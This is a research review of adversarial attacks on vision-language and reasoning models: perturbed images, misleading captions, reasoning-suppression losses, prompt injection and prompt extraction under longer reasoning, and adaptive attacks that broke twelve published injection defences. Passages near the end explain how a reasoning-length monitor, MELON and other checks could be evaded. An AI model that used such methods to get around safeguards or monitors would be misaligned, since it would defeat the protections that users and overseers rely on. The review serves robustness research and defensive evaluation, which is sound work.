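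To find out why models failed, human experts read the reasoning of GPT-4o, Qwen2-VL-7B and Llama 3.2 Vision 11B. For each model they took 50 errors on original problems and 50 on problems that the model had solved until someone varied them. They identified five types of error:

- faulty or missing steps in the reasoning
- misreading the image
- misreading the text
- matching the text to the wrong part of the image
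- arithmetic mistakes

Zhao, Gan and colleagues do not publish how common each type of error was, so their analysis can't show whether variations cause a different mixture of errors from ordinary difficulty. They do say that more of the errors arose in extracting information from the text and image, which fits another of their results. The gap between original and varied problems shrank from 3.0 points to 2.1 when they told Llama to describe the problem before solving it, and grew to 3.9 when they told it to answer without reasoning. The corresponding gaps for Qwen2-VL-7B were 4.1, 3.7 and 4.6 points, so the effect is consistent but small.

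### Does a misleading sentence do as much harm?

A false statement about an image can mislead a model without any change to the pixels. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* tested this on five open models, all built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B using reinforcement learning, which here rewarded correct final answers. The questions tested simple visual skills, such as counting chairs or saying whether a lamp is above a table.

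The researchers used two kinds of misleading text. In one condition, a false caption appeared before the question, for instance stating that the image showed five chairs when it showed three. In the other, the false statement was placed at the start of the model's own reasoning, and the model had to continue from there. A script picked a wrong answer at random from the options and wrote the text around it. As with RoMMath, nobody searched for the most damaging wording.

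Both kinds of text substantially reduced the accuracy of the open models. Adding an expression of doubt after the caption, such as "but I could be wrong", recovered part of the loss. True captions raised accuracy considerably, and adding similar doubt to them lowered it. The text therefore affected the models' answers whether it was true or false, which a test with only false captions could not have shown.

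Another condition works much like random noise for images. The researchers filled the reasoning section with an empty remark, which led the model to answer without thinking the question through. Across five models and five sets of questions, accuracy changed by less than 2.3 points in 23 of 25 cases and rose by 5 and 6 points in the other two. Interrupting the reasoning therefore did little harm, so the damage from a false opening must come mostly from its content.

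The models also weren't simply unsure and forced to guess. When the researchers added the option "I'm not sure", the models chose it in at most about 12% of cases on average in any condition, and accuracy usually fell slightly. In two models, Vision-R1 and VLAA-Thinker, a false opening drove the probability of the correct answer close to zero. Adding "but" after the opening restored much of that probability, which suggests that the models could still extract the right answer from the image.

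The study also checked whether each model's final answer matched the conclusion of its written reasoning. Qwen3-32B judged whether they matched, and two other judge models agreed with it in 89% to 94% of cases. When the reasoning began with a false statement, many correct answers contradicted the reasoning. The open models that kept the highest accuracy were also the most inconsistent, even on questions without misleading text. A model can therefore pass a robustness test with correct answers that contradict its reasoning. That may be acceptable to someone who needs only the answer, but accuracy hides a failure that matters to anyone who reads the reasoning to decide whether to trust the answer. Consistency is also a limited measure, because reasoning that agrees with the answer may not describe how the model reached it.

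Four commercial models, including o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, lost less accuracy than the open models and were more consistent. This comparison is fairer for captions than for false openings, because the researchers could write the false statement directly into the open models' reasoning but could only instruct the commercial models to begin with it. Such an instruction gives a model more evidence that something is wrong than the same statement placed in its reasoning. The researchers also excluded cases where a commercial model refused or returned nothing.

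### Would people make the same mistakes?

Researchers usually consider a perturbation harmless because a person would still give the right answer. They often assume this, but a few have tested it.

Zhao, Gan and colleagues gave four human experts 40 RoMMath problems in three versions (the original, one with changed text and one with a changed image). No expert saw the same problem twice. The experts scored 93.3% on the originals, 86.7% with changed text and 90.0% with changed images, and the researchers conclude that people are largely unaffected. But these drops of 6.6 and 3.3 points are larger than those of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which lost on average 2.8 points on the text variations and 2.4 on the image variations. With only 40 problems per condition, each human score is uncertain by roughly ±8 to 11 points. The results show that people are far better at these problems than the models were,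 but not that people are less sensitive to the variations.

Elsayed and colleagues tested optimised perturbations on 38 people. Each photograph appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a series of random patterns. The viewer then pressed a button to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The short exposure led viewers to make mistakes even on unaltered images, so small effects became measurable. It also limited the brain's use of feedback between visual areas, a process the classifiers lacked.

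Viewers made more mistakes on the attacked photographs than on unaltered ones or those with the flipped perturbation. With cats and dogs, 22 of 35 viewers did worse on the attacked version than on the flipped one, as did 16 of 24 with spiders and snakes and 23 of 32 with broccoli and cabbage. In a separate test, both answer choices were wrong. For example, a viewer might see an aeroplane, altered so that classifiers would label it a dog, and have to choose between cat and dog. Viewers picked the attacker's class more often than chance for all three pairs, so the perturbation did more than make the pictures harder to see.

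With unlimited time, people generally still recognised the original object. A claim that people resist an attack therefore needs to include how long they looked and which attack they faced. The attack matters because these perturbations were computed against classifiers, and PGD can't be run on a human brain.

Sometimes an attack changes a picture so much that the original label is no longer right. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to resist attacks on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, it correctly classified 73.71% of 10,000 test images at a budget of 8/255. Three members of the research team then classified the 2,629 attacked images it had misclassified, followed by the unaltered versions, with no time limit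 for the attacked images. Their accuracy was on average 25 percentage points lower on the attacked images. Assuming people would correctly classify every attacked image that the classifier got right, their average accuracy over all 10,000 would be 90.46%.

If people who have time to look can't find the labelled object in a changed image, the original label no longer applies and can't be used to judge whether a classifier is right. Bartoldson and colleagues checked for this using the three people and GPT-4 as a fourth participant. They kept an image if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. This rule excluded 727 of the 2,629 images as invalid. In 39% of those, the classifier and most of the people chose the same new class, so the attack had in effect replaced the object with a different one. The others showed no clear object.

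Removing the invalid images raised the classifier's accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. The gap stayed at about 17 points, so bad labels explain why nobody reaches 100% on this test but not why the classifier does worse than people. The human figures are probably too high, because they were calculated by counting all 7,371 images that the participants never saw as correct answers. They also come from three people who knew the project and were looking at pictures 32 pixels wide. Earlier work that Bartoldson and colleagues cite found invalid images at higher resolutions too, and found that people are easier to mislead with perturbations computed against a robust network. Invalid images could therefore become more common as multimodal models adopt more robust vision encoders, and researchers who test those models would need people to relabel a sample of the attacked images.

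## Does more reasoning make a model harder to fool with an altered image?

The main evidence that more reasoning makes a model more robust comes from OpenAI. In January 2025, Zaremba and colleagues reported that attacks on o1 models succeeded less often across a variety of tasks when the models spent more computation on reasoning, even without training against those attacks. On many text tasks, the attack success rate fell towards zero. On altered images it fell by only a few points, and accuracy on the unaltered originals also rose. The extra reasoning may have counteracted the attack or just made the model better at recognising pictures in general.

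### How reasoning helped against text attacks

The simplest text tasks were arithmetic problems. The prompt told the model to ignore everything between two tags, where the attacker could insert text, and then gave a problem such as 66 × 53. The attacker won if the model answered 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. One attack used many worked examples that all ended in the wrong answer the attacker wanted. Longer attacks worked better, but at any fixed length, the success rate tended to zero as the model reasoned more.

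Zaremba and colleagues found that more reasoning also helped against a much stronger attack, in which the attacker had the model's parameters and replaced words with soft tokens (arbitrary embedding vectors tuned by gradient descent). The extra reasoning helped in nearly all of these tasks, though attackers with enough unrestricted soft tokens still succeeded almost every time. An adversarial image also reaches the language model as vectors that an attacker has tuned, so the attacker's ability to tune continuous values can't fully explain why reasoning would help less with images.

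A more plausible explanation is that the attacks leave different amounts of correct information intact. In the arithmetic tasks, the problem is unchanged, and the prompt marks where the attacker's text begins and ends. Zaremba and colleagues say models must be able to separate a prompt into such parts to respond more safely. A pixel perturbation can cover the whole image, leaving the model without a clean copy.

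The text results were also weaker on more realistic tasks. Zaremba and colleagues took prompts that had worked at one level of reasoning effort and tried them at the others. The success rate fell from 36% at the lowest level to 21%, 20% and 19% at the top three. Within most levels, attacks succeeded more often when the model's reasoning was unusually long than when it was of typical length. Raising the effort setting can therefore lower the average risk, but a long chain of thought on a particular input doesn't show that the model has resisted an attack.

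### What the image experiment measured

The images came from Attack-Bard, a collection that Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Google’s Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, made to test Google's chatbot. They used a transfer attack computed on three public vision encoders: ViT-B/16, CLIP and the encoder from BLIP-2. For each photograph *x*_nat, they searched for an altered image *x* that maximised

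Σᵢ ‖ *f*ᵢ(*x*) − *f*ᵢ(*x*_nat) ‖², subject to max |*x* − *x*_nat| ≤ 16/255

where *f*ᵢ(*x*) stands for the features that encoder *i* produces. The attack is untargeted, since it only pushes the features away from those of the original photograph. In a small trial on 20 images, perturbations computed on a single encoder fooled Bard at most once, while those computed on all three fooled it four times.

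Dong and colleagues tested 100 images. Later studies use a set of 200 from the paper's code repository, *Attack Bard* (2023). In the original test, Bard described the main object wrongly in 22% of the altered images and GPT-4V in 45%. Neither made this mistake on the unaltered images.

Zaremba and colleagues gave the images to o1-v, their name for the image-capable version of o1, and asked it to choose a class label from those in the prompt. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) puts o1-v's attack success rate at 46% initially and 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown. On 200 images, that is a drop from 92 wrong answers to 78. These figures fit both McDonald and colleagues' description of a plateau well above zero and Zaremba and colleagues' description of a consistent improvement in robustness.

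The 46% for o1-v is close to the 45% for GPT-4V, but the two figures come from different tasks. Dong and colleagues counted only free descriptions that got the main object wrong, while Zaremba and colleagues counted any wrong label from a list with many similar classes. Calling a weevil a dung beetle fails the labelling task, but "a beetle on a leaf" might well have passed the description task.

If every wrong answer counts as a successful attack, the success rate also includes mistakes the model would have made anyway. In *RedPhys*, Lou, Zheng and Zhao (2026) counted attacks this way when they tested 13 models on questions about driving, robotics and other physical scenes. One attack, which changed only limited regions of each image, had an average success rate of 33.0%. But the models got 32.9% of the questions wrong with no attack, so the attack had almost no effect on average.

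For o1-v, we therefore also need to know how its errors on clean images changed. Zaremba and colleagues say that more reasoning improved accuracy on those images, but they plot the improvement without stating its size. They also used special prompting in the image experiment, unlike in the text experiments. The wording of those prompts is not public, as McDonald and colleagues note, so an outside researcher would struggle to reproduce the test exactly.

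Zaremba and colleagues anticipate the objection that they are presenting a general improvement in capability as an improvement in safety, a practice earlier researchers called "safetywashing". They reply that they don't believe their datasets are inherently correlated with capabilities, and that similar datasets have shown the opposite correlation. This defence is reasonable for the text results but less convincing for Attack-Bard, where accuracy rose on both the original and the altered photographs.

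### Comparing the gains on attacked and clean images

To find out whether reasoning protects against the attack, we can subtract its gain on clean images from its gain on attacked ones. Let *C* be clean accuracy and *A* attacked accuracy, with a subscript of 1 for the model with reasoning and 0 for the model without it:

difference in gains = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) − (*C*₁ − *C*₀)

Rearranging the same terms gives (*C*₀ − *A*₀) − (*C*₁ − *A*₁), the drop in accuracy under attack without reasoning minus the drop with reasoning. The result is positive if reasoning made the attack less damaging, and negative if the attack lowered accuracy more when the model reasoned. It can be negative even if reasoning raised the model's accuracy under attack.

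McDonald and colleagues published all four accuracies for five open models on Attack-Bard. Without reasoning, each model had to reply with only a label number. With reasoning, it first wrote a detailed description of the image and could use up to 500 tokens. Three models based on LLaVA chose from 30 labels and two larger models chose from 1,000, so accuracies are not comparable between the two groups. The table gives their results, with the gains in percentage points.

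| Model | Clean accuracy, without → with reasoning | Gain | Attacked accuracy, without → with reasoning | Gain | Difference in gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 69.5% → 82.0% | 12.5 | 38.0% → 44.5% | 6.5 | −6.0 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | 61.5% → 71.0% | 9.5 | 56.0% → 65.5% | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | 62.0% → 72.5% | 10.5 | 62.0% → 73.0% | 11.0 | +0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5% → 68.5% | 5.0 | 27.0% → 27.5% | 0.5 | −4.5 |
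| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0% → 67.5% | 10.5 | 13.0% → 18.0% | 5.0 | −5.5 |

Of the five models, only FARE-LLaVA and Delta2-LLaVA had adversarial training. In the other three, reasoning raised accuracy on attacked images but raised it more on clean ones. With reasoning, Qwen answered correctly on 10 more attacked images and 21 more clean ones. The attack therefore lowered its accuracy by 49.5 points with reasoning, compared with 44 points without it. The attacked accuracies alone would correctly show that reasoning improved Qwen's performance under attack, but a reader who saw only those might wrongly conclude that the attack had become less damaging.

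o1-v's accuracy on attacked images rose by 7 points. If its clean accuracy also rose by 7 points, the difference in gains is zero. If it rose by 2 points, the difference is 5 points in favour of reasoning.

The chain-of-thought results are limited because, unlike o1, none of these five models had reinforcement learning for long reasoning. The two prompts also differ in more than length. Only one asks for a description of the image, so part of the gain could come from the description rather than from any reasoning that follows it.

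McDonald and colleagues also tested InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, an open model that has such training. They forced it to use a set number of reasoning tokens, up to thousands per image. The extra tokens improved the ordinary version's accuracy on attacked images only a little. They ran this evaluation 30 times because results on only 200 images vary a lot. Repetition averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of images.

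### Could the differences be due to chance?

McDonald and colleagues ran McNemar's test separately on the clean and attacked images, and called a gain significant if its p-value was below 0.01. Only the two models with adversarial training gained significantly on attacked images. This fits the team's hypothesis that reasoning helps most when a model already has some resistance to attack.

These results depend heavily on the significance threshold, which is stricter than the more common 0.05. The gains on attacked images had p-values of 0.042 for LLaVA-v1.5 and 0.013 for Qwen, so both would be significant at 0.05. Only Llama, at 0.79, showed no sign of a gain. Llama's gain on clean images, at 0.019, also missed the stricter threshold, although McDonald and colleagues write that all the models benefit from reasoning on clean data.

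A significant gain on one set and a non-significant gain on the other don't show that the two gains differ. Gains of 12.5 and 6.5 points can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold even though both are compatible with a true gain of 9 points. To show that reasoning helps less under attack, researchers have to test the difference between the two gains.

The published figures allow a rough version of this test. A p-value corresponds to a number of standard errors, so dividing each gain by that number gives its approximate standard error. For LLaVA-v1.5, the clean gain of 12.5 points has a p-value of 0.00014, or 3.8 standard errors, which makes one standard error about 3.3 points. The same calculation gives 3.2 points for the attacked gain. If the two gains vary independently, the standard error of their difference is

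√(3.3² + 3.2²) ≈ 4.6 points

and the 95% interval around −6.0 runs from about −15 to +3. For Qwen the interval is about −12.7 to +1.7, and for Llama about −10.1 to +1.1. All three include zero, so none of these models on its own shows that the clean and attacked gains differ.

This calculation may overstate the uncertainty, because the clean and attacked sets contain the same photographs and reasoning may tend to help with the same ones in both. The three estimates also have the same sign and are similar in size, which makes it more likely that reasoning helps ordinary models less under attack. But the estimates are not independent, because every model answered questions about the same 200 photographs.

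Researchers who have the individual answers can score the effect of reasoning on the clean and attacked versions of each photograph. The score is +1 if reasoning turns a wrong answer into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse and 0 if it does neither. They then subtract the clean score from the attacked score for each photograph. The average of these differences is the difference in gains, and their spread gives the correct standard error.

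*Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tests DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot, with reasoning and with an empty chain of thought. Adding random noise to the camera images lowered the robot's success rate from 93.0% to 92.7% with reasoning, and from 92.7% to 91.2% with an empty chain of thought. The drops differ by 1.2 points, and paired tests on 12 combinations of task set and random seed found no significant effect (p = 0.59 by one test and 0.35 by another). The noise did so little harm that reasoning could prevent very little, so the result is weak evidence about an optimised attack.

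### What would equal gains establish?

Reasoning raised FARE-LLaVA's accuracy by 9.5 points on both clean and attacked images, or 19 more correct answers in every 200. That gain is useful to an operator, but the attack lowered accuracy by 5.5 points both with and without reasoning, so there is no sign that reasoning counteracted it.

Equal gains don't prove that reasoning had no protective effect either. Reasoning might have corrected some errors that the perturbation caused while introducing new errors on other attacked images, and the totals would hide both effects. Clean accuracy may also have less room to improve. A model that starts at 95% on clean images can gain at most 5 points there, while its attacked accuracy could rise by much more.

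Measuring the drop in accuracy as a proportion instead of in percentage points can reverse the conclusion. Without reasoning, Qwen's accuracy under attack was 23% of its clean accuracy (13.0 out of 57.0). With reasoning, it was 27% (18.0 out of 67.5). By this measure Qwen became slightly more robust, although its drop in percentage points grew. Llama's share fell from 43% to 40%, so reasoning didn't help it by either measure. LLaVA-v1.5 stayed at about 54% to 55%. Researchers should choose the measure before they see the results, and report all four accuracies so that readers can calculate the other measure.

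Attack-Bard uses the same images for every model and every level of reasoning effort. Even a larger gain on the attacked images would therefore not show that reasoning helps against perturbations computed for the model while it reasons.

### Can reasoning recover what the vision encoder lost?

In the usual design, the vision encoder processes the image before the language model begins to write, so longer reasoning still uses the same image features. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which tested the transfer attack M-Attack-V2 on OpenAI's o3, makes this argument and reports that visual reasoning added little robustness. Detecting an alteration doesn't reveal what the original image showed, and in some cases o3 detected suspicious marks but its final answer still described the content the attacker had planted.

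McDonald and colleagues separated image perception from reasoning more directly by having LLaVA-v1.5 describe each attacked image. They then gave only the description to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which picked a label with either low or high reasoning effort. Higher effort did not improve accuracy on the attacked images. In one example, LLaVA described an American coot, a black water bird, as "a colorful abstract representation of a person swimming", and Claude answered "seashore" at both levels of effort. Because the description gave no hint of a bird, more reasoning could not have led Claude to the right label except by luck.

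This setup is harsher than the conditions a real multimodal model faces, because a real model keeps access to the image features while it reasons and might find evidence it missed at first. But it can still misread those features. When McDonald and colleagues showed the ordinary InternVL model an attacked picture of a weevil, its reasoning mentioned the right feature, the insect's characteristic snout, four times, but stated that the snout was absent and ended in the wrong answer.

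Other experiments suggest that reasoning can worsen performance even without an optimised attack. *The Perceptual Observatory Characterizing Robustness and Grounding in MLLMs* (2025) compared thinking and non-thinking versions of InternVL-3.5 on original and altered images, and the thinking versions generally did worse. On original images, most of the answers that reasoning corrected came from short chains. On altered images, corrections were rare, and the model usually stopped reasoning early with high confidence. The two versions differ in training as well as in how much they reason, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of more reasoning.

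Some evidence suggests that reasoning does make a model harder to fool. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* found that models that reason in internal vectors were generally more vulnerable than models that write out their steps, in both text and multimodal tests. It suggests that written steps give a model more chances to reconsider a misleading signal. In Wang and colleagues' white-box experiment, OpenFlamingo kept a larger share of its accuracy with reasoning than without it when the attack targeted only the answer letter. That attack did not try to corrupt the reasoning, so the test may have been unusually favourable to reasoning.

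### Where extra reasoning helped open text models, and where it backfired

Zaremba and colleagues gave little detail about how they increased o1's reasoning. Wu, Xiang and colleagues tried to reproduce the text results on 12 open models with a public method called budget forcing (*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, July 2025). If a model reaches its token limit, the method ends the reasoning and asks for a final answer. If the model stops early, the method adds "Wait" so that it continues. They varied the limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens.

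More reasoning helped against two kinds of attack. In a prompt injection test, where a document contained an unrelated instruction, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of the instructions to ignoring about 75%. In a prompt extraction test, where a user tried to obtain a secret key from the model's instructions, it went from resisting about 60% of attempts to resisting about 80%. Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to explicit warnings in their prompts, such as telling the model not to follow instructions in the document, which the model recognised and applied better with more reasoning. Extra reasoning made little difference on harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every reasoning limit.

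The effect reversed when Wu and colleagues scored the reasoning instead of the final answer, counting a failure if forbidden material appeared anywhere in the chain of thought. This scoring is relevant when a developer shows users the reasoning. As the reasoning grew from 100 to 16,000 tokens, R1-Qwen-14B's robustness to prompt injection fell from about 90% to below 20%. Its robustness to prompt extraction fell by about 60%, and the models' robustness to harmful requests fell by 20% to 40%.

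Every extra token is another chance to write something forbidden, so the risk accumulates as it does over an attacker's repeated attempts. If the risk is 1 in 10,000 per token, the probability of at least one failure is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The scoring rule partly guarantees the direction of the result, because a longer chain that begins with the same text as a shorter one contains every failure in the shorter one and may add more. The experiments were still needed to measure the size of the effect.

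Whether the reversal matters depends on what the attacker wants. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that someone planting an instruction usually cares about the final output, so a model that discusses the instruction in its reasoning and then ignores it has done little harm. But if the attacker wants a secret key or dangerous instructions, they have it as soon as the model writes it in its reasoning, even if the model then refuses to repeat it.

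Hiding the reasoning doesn't remove the risk entirely. In a public competition that Wu and colleagues cite, participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal hidden reasoning at least 10 times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts. A model that uses tools while it reasons can also do damage before it answers. When Wu and colleagues simulated such tools, Phi-4-reason avoided unsafe calls in 100% of cases with a reasoning limit of 100 tokens, but in only about 87% with a limit of 8,000. This evidence is preliminary because the tools were simulated.

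Wu and colleagues used no images, so the benefit and the reversal may not carry over. A warning to ignore instructions in a document gives the model something specific to check, but a warning about altered pixels doesn't identify which parts of the picture to distrust. The risks from exposed reasoning seem more likely to carry over, since a model might transcribe a password from a screenshot while it reasons, or call a tool because of words planted in a photograph. To test this, researchers could vary the reasoning limit on the same clean and altered images, and score the chain of thought, the tool calls and the final answer separately.

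## Was the attack designed for a model that reasons?

A model may withstand an attack because it is robust, or because the attack was designed for a different kind of model. Researchers developed most image attacks for classifiers, which produce a label in one step. Such an attack does not target the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer, so it may miss the easiest way to make the model fail.

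### Defences that hid their gradients

The same problem arose earlier with gradient masking in defences for image classifiers. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classification. Red values of 118 and 119 both become 112. Because such tiny changes don't affect the output, the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to move in. But an attacker with a budget of 8/255 could raise the 118 to 126, which rounds to 128, so adversarial images may still exist. To look for them, the attacker can compute the gradient as if the rounding weren't there, then test the resulting image on the complete system.

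*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined defences of this kind, and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-tested a later group. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) cites both papers as evidence that variants of simple, known attacks regularly break defences published at leading conferences. The attackers mostly needed only to adapt existing methods to each defence.

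Randomness can also mislead an attacker. If a defence changes its input at random, the gradient from one run applies only to that version of the input. Attackers usually address this with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random versions.

Reasoning can obstruct an attack, even though nobody intended it as a defence, because the model generates its reasoning one token at a time, often at random, and gradients don't pass through those token choices. An attacker can hold one chain of thought fixed and compute how each pixel affects the final answer, but this ignores how the pixels would change the reasoning. If the model then produces a different chain, the attack may fail.

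### Changing the answer, changing the reasoning or preventing it

In *Stop Reasoning*, Wang and colleagues tested whether an attack designed for reasoning would work better. The prompt asked each model to write at least three sentences of reasoning before choosing an answer. The attacker had a budget of 16/255 and up to 200 PGD steps, and pursued one of three objectives:

- Change the answer. The loss depends only on the letter of the chosen option.
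- Change the reasoning as well. The loss also grows as the model's token probabilities in the reasoning move away from those for the original image.
- Suppress the reasoning. The loss also grows as the model becomes more likely to begin with a short sentence that states its answer.

The loss for suppressing the reasoning is

*L* = CE(answer letter, correct letter) − CE(output, answer template)

where CE is cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives the stated text a low probability. The template is a sentence such as "The answer is." When PGD raises *L*, it makes the correct letter less likely and the template more likely. If the attack works, the model skips the reasoning that the prompt asked for and gives a wrong answer immediately.

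The table shows accuracy under attack on A-OKVQA and ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. The last column compares how much reasoning helps under the suppression attack with how much it helps under the answer attack. Both are relative to the model without reasoning under the answer attack.

| Model and questions | No reasoning, answer attack | Reasoning, answer attack | Reasoning, suppression attack | Share of advantage left |
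|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, A-OKVQA | 0.74% | 36.22% | 12.02% | 32% |
| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 1.13% | 56.96% | 22.39% | 38% |
| MiniGPT4-7B, A-OKVQA | 0.76% | 16.06% | 2.87% | 14% |
| MiniGPT4-7B, ScienceQA | 1.17% | 31.51% | 11.20% | 33% |
| MiniGPT4-13B, A-OKVQA | 1.45% | 17.97% | 10.53% | 55% |
| MiniGPT4-13B, ScienceQA | 13.75% | 33.78% | 30.89% | 86% |
| OpenFlamingo, A-OKVQA | 3.52% | 11.14% | 4.95% | 19% |
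| OpenFlamingo, ScienceQA | 3.66% | 34.73% | 20.04% | 53% |

For LLaVA on A-OKVQA, reasoning appears to add 35.5 points of accuracy under attack. Suppressing the reasoning reduces that gain to 11.3 points. On ScienceQA, it reduces the apparent gain from 55.8 points to 21.3. The attack on the reasoning had an intermediate effect, leaving LLaVA with 21.88% accuracy on A-OKVQA and 49.27% on ScienceQA.

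Wang and colleagues conclude that their attack eliminates the extra robustness from reasoning. This is nearly true of MiniGPT4-7B on A-OKVQA, but reasoning kept most of its advantage for MiniGPT4-13B on ScienceQA. The answer attack was also unusually weak on that model without reasoning, leaving 13.75% accuracy compared with 1.17% for the smaller version. The larger model may be harder to attack, or the attack may have needed more than 200 steps.

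### Why some of the advantage remained

Wang and colleagues suggest that the gap remains because the prompts with and without reasoning differ and because the attack doesn't always stop the reasoning. On A-OKVQA, MiniGPT4 still reasoned in 5.35% of cases.

A shortcut in the attack probably also contributed. Generating new reasoning at every step would take too long, so the attack reuses the model's last response and refreshes it every 10 steps. It stops as soon as the model, given that old text, predicts a wrong answer letter. The model then writes a fresh response to the altered image, and if this response is correct, the attack counts as failed and doesn't resume. The fresh response has much more room to differ from the old text when it includes several sentences of reasoning than when it is a one-sentence answer. The shortcut may therefore make reasoning look more protective than it is.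 Continuing each attack until a fresh response was wrong would show how large this effect is.

Reasoning did make the attacker's task harder, however. When the attack on the answer succeeded, the reasoning had also changed in 98% of cases for LLaVA and 84% for OpenFlamingo, although the loss didn't include the reasoning. Wang and colleagues also read 100 responses from each model under the attack on the reasoning. Successful attacks had usually changed a fact that the answer depended on, while failed ones had often changed only incidental details. An attacker who targets the reasoning therefore has to change such a fact, but the loss doesn't identify which words matter.

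This may explain why targeting the reasoning as well as the answer sometimes made the attack less effective. MiniGPT4-7B's accuracy on A-OKVQA was 29.06% when the attacker targeted both, compared with 16.06% when the attacker targeted the answer alone. A study that used only the combined attack would have reported about ten times the accuracy measured under the suppression attack.

Reasoning also protected MiniGPT4 better when the attacker had to produce a particular wrong answer. Without reasoning, the attack succeeded on 86.92% of A-OKVQA questions and 85.27% of ScienceQA questions. With reasoning, suppressing the reasoning succeeded on 62.84% and 64.91%. This was only slightly better than the answer attack on A-OKVQA, which succeeded on 61.19%. Suppressing the reasoning seems to be enough to cause an error, but it seems much less reliable for producing the specific error the attacker wants.

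On easier questions, reasoning gave almost no protection. When the task was to pick a photograph's label from 4, 8 or 16 options, accuracy under the answer attack was 0% without reasoning and 1% to 4% with it.

These are small models from 2023 with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and their reasoning was only a few sentences long. They had no reinforcement learning for long reasoning, and LLaVA needed extra training to reason. A current model might be much harder to stop from reasoning, particularly if its developer opens the reasoning section automatically so that the model can't begin with an answer. The attacker would then have to make the model close that section early. The experiment shows that a different loss can reverse most of an apparent robustness gain, but not how large the effect would be on current models.

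### Could a monitor catch a model that stops reasoning?

Zaremba and colleagues found a text attack with a similar aim, which they call "think less". Human testers discovered a prompt that led OpenAI's models to use less computation for reasoning. The researchers added this prompt to their attack that uses worked examples, with 64 examples, and compared it with the same attack without the prompt. The prompt considerably shortened o1-mini's reasoning and made the attack much more successful. It had less effect on o1-preview, though Zaremba and colleagues note that other prompts might work better.

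They also point out that developers can detect this attack with a monitor that flags unusually little reasoning. Wang and colleagues are less optimistic about detection in their setting. They report that a simple check of the output for missing reasoning gives many false alarms, because a model doesn't need to reason about a simple image.

The false alarms matter because most inputs are harmless. Suppose 100 of 100,000 images are attacks, and a monitor catches 95% of them but also flags 5% of the harmless images. It will flag 95 attacks and 4,995 harmless images, so fewer than 2% of its warnings will be correct. Those warnings would be a poor basis for blocking users, but they could be useful if the developer instead reran the flagged inputs with a minimum amount of reasoning. A better monitor would also compare the length of the reasoning with what is normal for that type of question.

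Such a monitor would miss many attacks. In most of the other text attacks that Zaremba and colleagues tested, the amount of reasoning barely changed, and in some it increased. An attacker who knew about the monitor could also try to make the model write irrelevant reasoning of a normal length. A claim that monitoring protects a model therefore needs testing against attacks designed to evade the monitor.

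### Twelve text defences under stronger attacks

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 published defences for language models, using attackers who knew the defence. The defences included adding protective instructions to the prompt, training the model on known attacks, filtering suspicious text and running a hidden check. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

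The original tests typically used a fixed list of old attacks or a general search method with little computation. Nasr and colleagues instead had a language model propose an attack, observe the result and try again. One version trained the attacking model with reinforcement learning, and another used an evolutionary search that kept the most promising attempts and revised them. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions planted in data, the reported attack success rate was 2%, but the new search succeeded 96% of the time.

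The results for a defence called MELON separate the effect of a stronger search from the effect of knowing the defence. MELON runs an AI agent twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise in the second run. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON flags the action as caused by planted text. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, the search succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacking model wasn't told about the defence. When the attacking model was told MELON's full design, it found instructions that took effect only in the first run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

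The experiments also show why a 0% success rate for an old attack can be meaningless. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for AI agents, a standard attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. Any defence tested only with that attack would have scored perfectly on this model. The new search succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of cases.

Some defences still reduced the search's success rate. Spotlighting, which marks parts of the prompt to help the model tell trusted from untrusted text, lowered it from 75% to 47% against GPT-5 Mini, but only from 100% to 99% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. A filter called PIGuard lowered the rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro to 71%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger search would also break GPT-5 Mini reliably, though they did not run one.

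More than 500 people also attacked the models in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. People and the automated search both attempted 29 combinations of model, task and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69% with up to 800 queries. This comparison favours the humans, because many people attempted each combination and the search ran only once. Three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Human testers therefore found weaknesses that the search missed, but a typical individual was not necessarily better.

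### What carries over to images

The 12 defences dealt only with text, so their success rates don't predict how well an image defence will hold up. The problem with fixed attacks still applies to images, for instance to scores on Attack-Bard.

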